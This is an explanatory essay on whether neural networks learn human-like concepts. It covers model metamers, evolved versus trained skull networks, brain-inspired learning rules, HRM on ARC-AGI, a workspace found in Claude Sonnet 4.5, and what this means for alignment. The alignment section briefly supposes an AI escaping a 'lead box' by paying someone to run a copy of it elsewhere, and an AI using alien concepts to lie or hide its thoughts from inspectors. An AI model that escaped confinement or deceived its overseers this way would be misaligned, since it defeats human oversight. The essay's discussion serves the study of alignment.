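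Backpropagation could explain this result, since networks that otherwise differed a lot all used it. But many of the networks had also learned from the same photographs. Networks trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many pictures often agreed better with people, so at least part of the gap came from the data. Later, the errors of Imagen, which was trained with a different objective, matched people's as closely as those of any model tested up to then.

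### Pictures that only a network finds the same

Two lights can look identical to people even though they contain different mixtures of wavelengths, because the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their method. They chose a natural picture and one layer of a network, then adjusted an artificial picture until it produced the same activity in that layer. The later layers receive only this activity, so the network must give both pictures the same label.

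Very different pictures can produce the same response in a network. For example, a unit that adds the brightness of two pixels responds with 4 to the pairs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), so no later layer that depends on this unit alone can tell them apart. All visual systems discard some information in this way, and human vision discards a great deal. Researchers use metamers to test whether a network discards the same information as people do.

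Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from more than a dozen vision networks into 16 categories. People could recognise many of the metamers made from early layers, but those made from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result.

Training without labels, training on repainted photographs and removing fine detail did not close the gap between networks and people. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures with tiny changes designed to cause errors, narrowed the gap most but did not close it. It changes the training examples but still uses backpropagation.

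In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but pictures that had to match the activity of several networks could look natural. Much of the strangeness therefore seems peculiar to individual networks. If backpropagation caused every network to discard the same information that people keep, pictures that matched several networks should look just as strange. However, matching several networks is also a stricter requirement, which rules out more of the pictures that differ from the original.

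The search method also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used other networks as judges and found that they too had trouble recognising late-layer metamers of ordinary networks. A search that doesn't use gradients found other pictures that also left a network's response unchanged, and the judges recognised these much more easily. This suggests that metamers may be an unusually strange sample of the pictures that a network fails to distinguish, although this comparison did not use human judges.

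### The same skull from two kinds of search

In the canary example, two networks gave identical answers but had different hidden layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a visual counterpart. Its networks receive the position of one point in a picture and output its colour, so running a network on every point draws the whole picture. Researchers can also draw what each hidden unit contributes, because each unit has a value at every point.

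Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more favourites from 15 pictures, and the program made altered copies of the networks that had generated them, changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to continue, and nobody had to aim for a particular result. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

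Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it to draw the same skull, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the usual training method. Each step uses backpropagation to find how to change the weights to reduce the error, then adjusts them in that direction. The skulls drawn by the two networks looked identical.

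The hidden units of the evolved and trained networks differed. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and most units showed irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without moving anything else.

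Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the other kind fractured and entangled. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate the difference with the function $y=|x|$. If $r(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, a network could compute the function in either of these ways:

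$$y=k\,[r(x)+r(-x)]\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=a\,r(x)+b\,r(-x).$$

With $k=a=b=1$, both give $|x|$. Raising $k$ to 1.2 makes both sides steeper and keeps the symmetry. Raising $a$ to 1.2 changes only the right-hand side, which breaks the symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull network was just as well organised, but with each feature spread over so many units that no single unit revealed it. They looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The difference remained, as it did with a more standard type of unit.

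### What the skull says about the search

The comparison changed several things at once. Picbreeder used random changes instead of gradients, started with small networks and let them grow, had no fixed target and relied on human choices. Kumar and colleagues say they are not blaming gradient descent itself. They cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce given pictures without human guidance. Together, the experiments test evolution with and without a fixed target, but gradient descent only with one.

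| | Fixed target picture | No fixed target, people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Larger networks than the originals | Well-organised networks |
| Gradient descent | Disorganised networks | No established method |

The first row is evidence that the goal matters, because the evolutionary algorithm was the same and only the goal and the human guidance differed. But extra units and connections are only weak evidence of disorganisation. The empty cell means nobody knows whether gradient descent without a fixed target would produce a well-organised skull.

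In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and the face appeared before the skull. Kumar and colleagues think later pictures inherited the symmetry from earlier ones, whereas gradient descent optimised directly for the target. But people like symmetrical pictures, so symmetry may have come first because the visitors chose pictures that had it. Some of the evolved networks' human-like organisation may therefore come from those choices, much as image classifiers get their categories from the people who labelled the pictures.

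Architecture accounts for some of the difference. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its units became symmetrical, although this result was fragile. They also trained a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. Removing the same number of weights in other ways did not help. The best number of layers depended on the picture.

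Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change slightly before an AI model stopped recognising the picture. This measure of organisation is debatable, since a network could also score well because small changes have little effect on it.

A change of objective also helps. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to compress the first network's activity and then reconstruct it. In one version, it has to squeeze a unit's values at all 65,536 points of the butterfly picture through a layer of just two units. The first network then minimises

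$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

so it has to draw the butterfly using patterns that are easy to compress. Its units became visibly more regular and symmetrical, although the results varied with the starting weights and the network drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. This is the most direct evidence that backpropagation is not the whole problem, because the network still learned through it.

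Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterflies by eye, but in another test they measured how much their method sped up learning. They trained a small language-model-style network on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, the network typically took 98,000 steps to solve the other half. Adding the best version of their method cut this to 8,000. In some other versions, a second network with fixed random weights also sped up learning, so part of the benefit may come just from forcing the activity to be simpler.

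Better organisation may also reduce forgetting. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on one part of a picture or function and measured the damage to the rest. Well-organised networks forgot substantially less if the new examples fitted their existing organisation, but too large a change could still break that organisation. Song and colleagues had attributed forgetting to backpropagation, but in these tests networks with the same learning rule forgot different amounts. Both explanations could be right, since the learning rule and the existing representation each affect how far a change spreads.

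### From one skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign that it had no single procedure for addition. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace items at given positions in a list of numbers but not in a list of words.

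These examples are weak evidence, because each was attempted only three times and replacing words in a sentence conflicts with keeping it grammatical. A more serious problem is that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues fairly warn that the disorganisation may remain when such errors disappear, just as the trained skull looked perfect despite the disorganisation behind it. Researchers therefore have to look inside the models to test the hypothesis.

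Evidence about how networks work internally is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that relied on many rules for particular squares, and work on Anthropic's Claude that found it added 36 and 59 partly through rough estimates. People use rough estimates too, so this may not be a difference from human thinking. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly patterns of activity for days of the week, colours and counting in language models, which suggest that the models' representations are well organised. They also cite a finding that GPT-5, released in 2025, followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning.

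Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in an organised way and rarer ones in fragments. This would also explain why the skull network didn't encode symmetry once. It had only one skull to draw, so it gained nothing from doing so. They propose training one network on many skulls, which would test this explanation directly. Until someone does, the skull example shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different representations, but not how often this happens in large models.

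The experiment also compares networks with an ideal of good organisation, not with people. Nobody has shown that the brain represents a skull the way the Picbreeder network does.

### Causes and remedies

Training on repainted photographs made ResNet-50 rely more on shape, but this doesn't necessarily show that ordinary photographs caused its weaker reliance on shape. Children prefer shape without ever seeing repainted pictures. A defender of brain-like learning could argue that a better learning rule would find the shape in ordinary pictures, and that the special data only compensate for a poor rule.

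This argument is weaker because children and networks have different experience. Children see objects move, walk round them and pick them up, which makes shape more informative than it is in a collection of photographs. This difference in data could explain the gap even if the learning rule were the same. Jacob and colleagues' results on depth, hidden parts and natural parts of objects leave all four ingredients as possible causes.

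A direct test would train copies of the same network on the same photographs, each with a different learning rule, then compare the copies' shape preferences, errors and metamers. None of these studies did that. At least one alternative rule would also have to learn about as well as backpropagation, because a network that recognises few objects makes different mistakes for that reason alone. In Leutenegger's comparison, none of the alternatives came close to backpropagation's accuracy.

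## What brain-inspired designs have added in practice

Brain-like learning could be useful even if it didn't make a network's concepts more human. People learn with far less data and energy than today's networks, pick up new skills without losing old ones, and are rarely fooled by tiny changes to a picture. Some engineers have tried to reproduce these strengths by copying what they take to be the brain's learning rule, while others have copied part of its layout or a single mechanism.

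### What people do better

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue that the brain is a sensible place to look for ideas because it already learns efficiently. They add that finding an engineer's method in the brain is a reason to keep developing that method. They point to people's ability to learn a concept from a few examples, which the networks of the time could not match.

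*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) also considers energy use. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain therefore uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, nearly 300 times less. But much of this difference probably comes from the brain's hardware, whose neurons are silent most of the time, so a brain-like learning rule running on ordinary chips would not automatically save energy.

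Continual learning has produced a clearer success. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took their idea from evidence that the brain protects the synapses that store a learned skill. When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, their method minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

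$L_B$ is the error on task B, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, and $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on that weight. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and two weights have $F_i$ values of 10 and 0.1. Moving each by 0.5 then adds 2.5 to the objective for the first weight and 0.025 for the second, so the network learns task B mostly by changing weights that task A hardly uses. The weight changes are still computed by backpropagation, and the idea borrowed from the brain enters as an extra term in the objective.

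Results are similar for small changes to the input. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first stage of several image classifiers with a fixed model of V1, including noise like that of real neurons. They trained the remaining layers in the usual way, and the classifiers became harder to fool with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that changes designed to fool networks also led people to make errors when the pictures appeared for less than a tenth of a second.

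### Learning rules on harder tasks

Replacing backpropagation has been much harder. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation. These alternatives came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits but not on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. In networks with the same architecture, backpropagation classified about 29 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, feedback alignment about 7 per cent, and the versions of target propagation less than 2 per cent.

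Even backpropagation's score was low for the time, because the researchers had also made the architecture more biologically realistic. An ordinary convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in the picture, but neurons in different places have no obvious way to share weights. Removing this sharing lowered backpropagation's score by about seven percentage points.

Predictive coding has improved since then. Pinchetti and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks – Made Simple* that it can match backpropagation on small images in convolutional networks of five to seven layers. As they added layers, however, backpropagation improved and predictive coding got worse. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) dealt with part of this problem in *μPC* by rescaling the signals between layers, which let them train networks of up to 128 layers. They used simple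 tasks such as recognising digits, which need far fewer layers, so the result shows that predictive coding can train very deep networks but not yet that doing so is useful.

Equilibrium propagation, a relative of contrastive Hebbian learning, nudges the output slightly towards the target instead of fixing it at the target. In 2022, Laborieux and Zenke used a refined version to match backpropagation on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across. Lin, Bal and Sengupta (2025) extended the method to deeper networks by adding error signals at intermediate layers, and tested it on collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

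These successes count against the hope that a different learning rule will give different concepts. Laborieux and Zenke's version works well because it computes the same gradients as backpropagation in a different way. A rule that makes the same changes to the weights should produce the same representations, so it would make backpropagation more believable as an account of the brain without making the network any more human-like.

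### A hierarchy that hardly mattered

In 2025, results from a small model seemed to show that a brain-inspired architecture could solve problems that increasing a model's size alone could not. Wang, Li and colleagues tested their *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM) on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to another grid. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 40.3 per cent of the public test puzzles, more than some far larger language models of the time.

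HRM has two modules that repeatedly update their activity, a slow one meant to plan and a fast one that handles details. Wang and colleagues took this arrangement from the brain, where some areas work on longer timescales than others. They also passed errors back through only the last step of the computation. Passing them back through every step would require the network to store and replay its past activity, which seems implausible for a brain.

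The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested what produced HRM's score and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM solved 32 per cent of the hidden puzzles, still a strong result for its size. But when the researchers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score stayed within about five percentage points. The score depended much more on an outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back in and refines it, and on training with many altered copies of the puzzles, including the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle.

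Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) then dropped the biological rationale in *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights, solved 45 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On very hard sudokus it scored 87 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for HRM. She also tested her model with HRM's learning rule, which sends errors back through only the last step and which Wang and colleagues had defended as more brain-like. This reduced the sudoku score from 87 to 57 per cent.

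Neither score is close to the current best. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those models are vastly larger, so the small models are still interesting for how well they perform with few weights, but the brain-inspired hierarchy explains little of their performance.

### Concepts as settings

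A brain-inspired design could offer more than better puzzle scores. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a network that keeps its concepts separate from its perception, as people do when they talk about last night's dinner without seeing it. Their CATS Net stores each concept as a list of 20 numbers. One module turns this list into a set of gates, and another uses the gated features of a picture to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture shows an apple.

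A gate multiplies a feature. If a picture has feature values of 1, 2 and 3, and the concept sets the gates to 0, 1 and 0.5, the next stage receives 0, 2 and 1.5. Another concept sets the gates differently, so the same picture can produce a different answer. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the lists. On ImageNet, accuracy for the 1,000 learned concepts ranged from 86 to 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

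A network can also pass a concept to another network. Guo and colleagues trained a teacher on 100 categories and a student on 99 of them, then fitted a translation between their concept lists. Given only the translated list for the missing category, the student recognised it with 73 per cent accuracy on average. In a related experiment, word2vec embeddings served as the concepts, and the network was 75 per cent accurate in judging pictures of a category it had never seen. Relations learned from text were good enough to guide a vision system, which fits the idea that text and pictures share some structure.

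The comparison with the brain used fMRI recordings from 26 people who named pictures of 95 objects. The researchers applied RSA to activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a large region of higher visual cortex involved in recognising objects.

| Source of the dissimilarity table | Match with higher visual cortex |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.007 |
| CATS Net's concepts | 0.04 |
| 49 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices | 0.056 |
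| Noise ceiling | 0.25 |

CATS Net's score is much closer to that of the human-derived dimensions than to ResNet-50's, and it measures only what the network's concepts add to the visual features the network started from. But that score, 0.04, is about a sixth of the ceiling. Even the dimensions taken from people's judgments reach less than a quarter of the ceiling, so these recordings may not be a very sensitive test of concepts.

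It is also hard to attribute the match to the brain-inspired part of CATS Net. The network takes its visual features from a ResNet-50 already trained by backpropagation on labelled photographs. It is then trained further on yes-or-no questions, so comparing it with ResNet-50 can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the extra training. Letting the network learn its own concept lists, instead of giving it fixed random ones, raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the standard version, but from 79 to 95 per cent when each module had a single layer.

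Of 30 copies of CATS Net with different starting weights, 14 developed a similar pattern, and these matched the brain slightly better than the rest. Guo and colleagues suggest that brains and networks under similar constraints tend towards the same solution, which is close to Sotala's hypothesis, but more than half the copies did not share that pattern. A single copy's similarities correlated at only about 0.06 to 0.07 with the dimensions from human choices, while averaging the similarities across all 30 copies raised the correlation to 0.29. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual networks, so the copies share something human-like, but any one of them is mostly unlike people. The design also covers only concepts that can be seen, and the researchers accept that "justice" or "freedom" would be harder.

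### Child-sized input

If networks need so much data because backpropagation is a poor learning rule, they should fail when given only what a child receives. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. A boy wore a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of usable video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. A network learned to produce similar activity for a video frame and the words spoken at the same moment, and different activity for frames and words from different moments.

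The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the boy's surroundings. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67 per cent on the same test. The smaller network's score fell to 35 per cent with unfamiliar objects against plain backgrounds, which means that many of its word meanings were tied to the boy's own toys and rooms.

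The network was trained with ordinary backpropagation and had no built-in knowledge of words or objects, so the result counts against the view that children need special mechanisms to begin connecting words with things. It doesn't show that the network learns as well as a child. The network received the speech as written words, so it didn't have to find them in a stream of sound. But the boy could point, reach and get an answer, and he experienced about a hundred times more than the camera recorded.

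The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, addresses a similar question about text. Models in its larger category may train on up to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported that the best entries in the first contest scored higher on its language tests than models trained on trillions of words. The winners had changed the transformer architecture. Many other teams gave their networks simple material before hard material, which is closer to a child's experience, but this mostly made little difference.

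In the second contest, the best entry combined the standard objectives of predicting the next word and filling in missing words. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report that none of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Entries that used more computation generally did better. This result weakens the comparison with children, because a network can go through the same text many times while a child hears most sentences once. The 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes through the data.

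Models trained with ordinary learning rules can learn a fair amount of grammar and some word meanings from about as much data as a child gets. The tests are narrow, and passing them requires far less than a teenager's command of language, but the results make it harder to attribute the whole difference in how much data models and people need to backpropagation.

### A workspace nobody designed

HRM's builders gave it a brain-like structure that contributed little. By contrast, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary language models developed a structure resembling one proposed for the human mind through training. The researchers work at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

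Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, starts from the fact that most of what the brain does happens without awareness. Specialised processes run in parallel, doing things like recognising faces or keeping the body upright. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of these processes, and a person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about what the information in such a workspace does, but take no position on whether a model with one has experiences.

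They looked for information that a model is in a position to put into words, even if it never does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the words the model goes on to produce:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ when the model processes word $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity of the last layer at the same word or a later one. Averaging over word positions in 1,000 texts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Each word's score corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that a few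 of these directions can reproduce.

In one test, researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. The researchers could also change these contents. When the model had picked soccer as its sport, replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made it answer "rugby".

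Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space was special by splitting the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. With both parts rescaled to the same strength, swapping the inside part put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

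Other tasks hardly used the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) singles out an experiment in which the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and pick out an answer from a passage.

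### How far the structure matches

These results concern what the J-space does. Dehaene and Naccache developed the version of the theory that ties the workspace to particular neurons, and their commentary lets us compare the structures as well.

| | Workspace in the brain, according to the theory | J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Neurons with long fibres, densest in prefrontal and other association areas | Layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, in units that also do other work |
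| Capacity | Roughly one conscious content at a time, with three or four items in working memory | About 25 active word directions, but only about six unrelated words from a list |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none | A sharp switch between two readings of an ambiguous input |
| Broadcast | Through loops that also return to earlier stages | Forwards, to later layers and later words |
| Specialised processors | Largely separate modules | No demonstrated separate modules |

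The evidence on entry to the workspace comes from blending the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and putting the result into a sentence. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement didn't use the lens, so the boundary is not just a product of that method. But a network that has to settle on one country would need to switch somewhere, even without a workspace. In the brain, the corresponding event is a burst of activity that amplifies and sustains itself.

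To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly units in the next layer amplified J-space directions, and found that they did so up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. They also identified a small set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words, that seemed to specialise in passing on J-space content. When they planted a concept in the model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything, it named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. Switching off those heads cut this to 9 per cent but changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce how often the model named the concept.

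### Objections to the workspace claim

Several critics dispute the name "workspace", and some go further. Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, argues that there is no workspace at all, because information in a transformer moves only forwards while it processes a word and cannot return to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the brain's loops have no direct counterpart in the model. Dehaene and Naccache reply in part that successive layers may stand in for successive moments, and that each word the model writes becomes input for the next. They still count the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference.

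In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space an unfalsifiable measure of consciousness. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article about the dispute, he objects that the researchers dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that come naturally with being reportable. He also points out that the logit lens, an older and simpler tool, already finds much of the same structure. The objection about dropped requirements has some merit, as the table shows. The objection about the logit lens challenges the method's novelty, but if anything it makes the structure more credible, since two tools find it.

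Anthropic also published invited reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system. The lens selects directions that affect later words, so it would tend to find influential directions even if each worked through a separate mechanism. They also doubt the estimates of capacity, because the lens detects only concepts that correspond to single words or pieces of words.

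Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, provided the most useful check. In his commentary, he reports reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that Anthropic did not train. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but not of every detail about its structure, and he offered no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

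Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible thought, which brains and machines reach independently. Nanda's explanation is simpler: a network that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and it is efficient to store them in a form that many of its parts can read, much as programmers use a common data format across a program. In both explanations, the similarity comes from the task and doesn't require a brain-like learning rule. If Nanda is right, however, the similarity may only be that brains and networks both need working memory.

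## What human-like concepts would mean for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Sotala studied human-like concepts because he thought they would help with this. If an AI understands "suffering" or "consent" as people do, people can tell it to prevent suffering or respect consent. If its concepts are different, it could follow those instructions as it understands them and still do something terrible.

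### From undefinable concepts to shared ones

Sotala's workshop paper starts from the premise that an advanced AI may have to act on concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define formally. Even simpler concepts are hard to define. Sotala's later post takes an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2012 considered confining an AI with the rule "stay within this lead box here" but doubted that anyone could define the box rigorously enough. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI has left the box if it pays someone to run a copy of it elsewhere.

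But people can teach a concept without defining it. In the discussion under *My new paper*, Sotala's forum post announcing the paper, a reader noted that you can teach someone what the moon is by pointing at it. Sotala agreed that this was roughly what he meant. He hoped to build a system that could learn the concepts itself, without being given a complete list of conditions.

His next premise is that the brain forms concepts using a small set of rules, which engineers could copy. The 2015 post adds another route, in which a system gets human-like concepts mostly from its training data. When people label actions as "leaving the box" or "staying inside", their labels reflect how they divide up the world. A system that learns to predict those labels may learn to divide it up the same way.

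So far, the evidence favours the second route. Networks trained through backpropagation have learned many human-like relations from text and photographs, and no brain-like learning rule has clearly done better. But most of the comparisons with people used concrete things such as animals, tools and fruit, so the argument is best supported for concepts like these. It matters least to alignment there, because engineers can easily check whether a system recognises a dog.

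### Bodies, evolution and other people

The final version of Sotala's abstract lists several "major challenges". One is the need to compare concepts between people and machines, and the others concern how people come to have their concepts. An early version called these challenges "complications", but a reader objected that the paper treated them as core problems.

Human thought depends partly on having a body. Language models match people's ratings worst for properties related to movement. Well-being plausibly involves pain, tiredness and hunger, which a model learns about only from descriptions. In the comments on his post, Sotala acknowledged that sufficiently human-like starting concepts might in practice require "a very human-like design including a humanoid body".

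Evolution has also shaped human thinking. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that children learn to share partly because they inherit a tendency to return favours. An AI without that tendency could receive the same lessons and learn a different general rule. This is a particular problem for the data route, because the lessons may be enough only for a learner that already has the right inclinations.

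Finally, concepts are social. Whether something counts as a right, for example, depends on what a community recognises, and communities argue about this and change their minds. An AI that learned the concept of a right perfectly from one decade's texts could be out of date in the next, so it would have to keep learning from people.

### Checking for a match

Sotala proposed testing an AI's concepts with a method from neuroscience. In a 2011 experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues, people in a scanner saw names and drawings of tools and dwellings. The researchers trained a program on the brain activity that the names produced in all but one of the participants. They then used it to identify whether each drawing showed a tool or a dwelling from the remaining participant's brain activity. This worked reliably for 8 of the 12 participants.

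Sotala suggested building a similar translation between a person and an AI, so that the brain activity for "cat" would map to the AI's representation of a cat. Engineers could make this part of training by requiring that a program fitted to human brain activity also sort the AI's concepts.

Telling tools from dwellings is a very coarse test, however. The networks that matched monkey brains while using only a patch in each picture show that a network can score well on a limited set of items but tell them apart in a completely different way than brains do. An AI could pass a similar test for "harm" by detecting shouting, if every harmful example involved it.

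### Cases nobody has met

The most serious objection in the comments came from a reader called orthonormal, who worried about how an AI would classify things that people have never encountered and may not be able to understand fully, such as the products of advanced nanotechnology or a general strategy for manipulating human minds. He was not worried that it would misclassify familiar kinds of suffering. Many different concepts of "good" could agree on every familiar case and still disagree about the unfamiliar ones.

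A concept can fail to settle a new case even when the original examples contained no errors. Before aeroplanes, people could agree about who owned a piece of land without deciding how far up the ownership went. Once aircraft began to cross private land, courts and lawmakers had to decide, because the old cases didn't contain the answer.

Orthonormal added that a system looking for the best action is likely to pick one of these cases. Suppose it misjudges 1 per cent of possible plans. A plan chosen at random is then very probably one it has judged correctly. But if it compares 500 plans, and its errors are independent, the probability that it has misjudged at least one is

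$$1-0.99^{500}\approx0.99.$$

If a system greatly overrates one of the plans it is considering, it will choose that plan. It could therefore agree with people about 99 per cent of plans and still regularly choose bad ones.

Sotala replied that an AI could judge new situations by its old values, much as people do. He also argued that if human values don't settle a question, a wide range of answers must be equally good. That is reasonable for some questions, but people often have firm views about something as soon as they understand it. Someone who has never thought about a particular technique for secretly changing people's opinions may still object strongly when they hear of it. The AI would have to predict that objection, and none of its training examples would have tested whether it could.

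Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives energy and inertial mass as examples of concepts that depended on a Newtonian universe. Physicists had to rework them when relativity replaced Newton's theory. They could check the new versions against experiments, but there is no comparable experiment for a new version of "well-being".

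### When some concepts are alien

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most tasks) would probably share our everyday concepts, such as dogs and tables, but also have concepts that we lack. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. But people have repeatedly replaced their concepts in physics with more useful ones, and a more capable system would presumably do so again. It would also invent concepts for particular purposes, as the inventors of chess did with the pawn. The essay suggests that scientific and special-purpose concepts make up a fair share of any system's concepts, so alien concepts might not be rare.

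Even a few such concepts could do a lot of damage if important decisions depended on them. People inspecting the system might follow nine steps of its reasoning and wrongly assume they had understood the tenth. The essay warns that this would make it easier for a system to lie or hide its thoughts. Such concepts could also undermine a safety rule. If a system has learned to obey human beings and then adopts a theory of the world that has no category "human being", nobody knows what the rule will make it do.

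The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more hopeful. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, they argue that AI systems could mean things quite foreign to us, and that we could still find ways to communicate with them. Similarly, a physicist can explain the dangers of a reactor to someone who knows no quantum mechanics by talking about leaks and illness. This works only if the physicist is honest or someone else can check the explanation.

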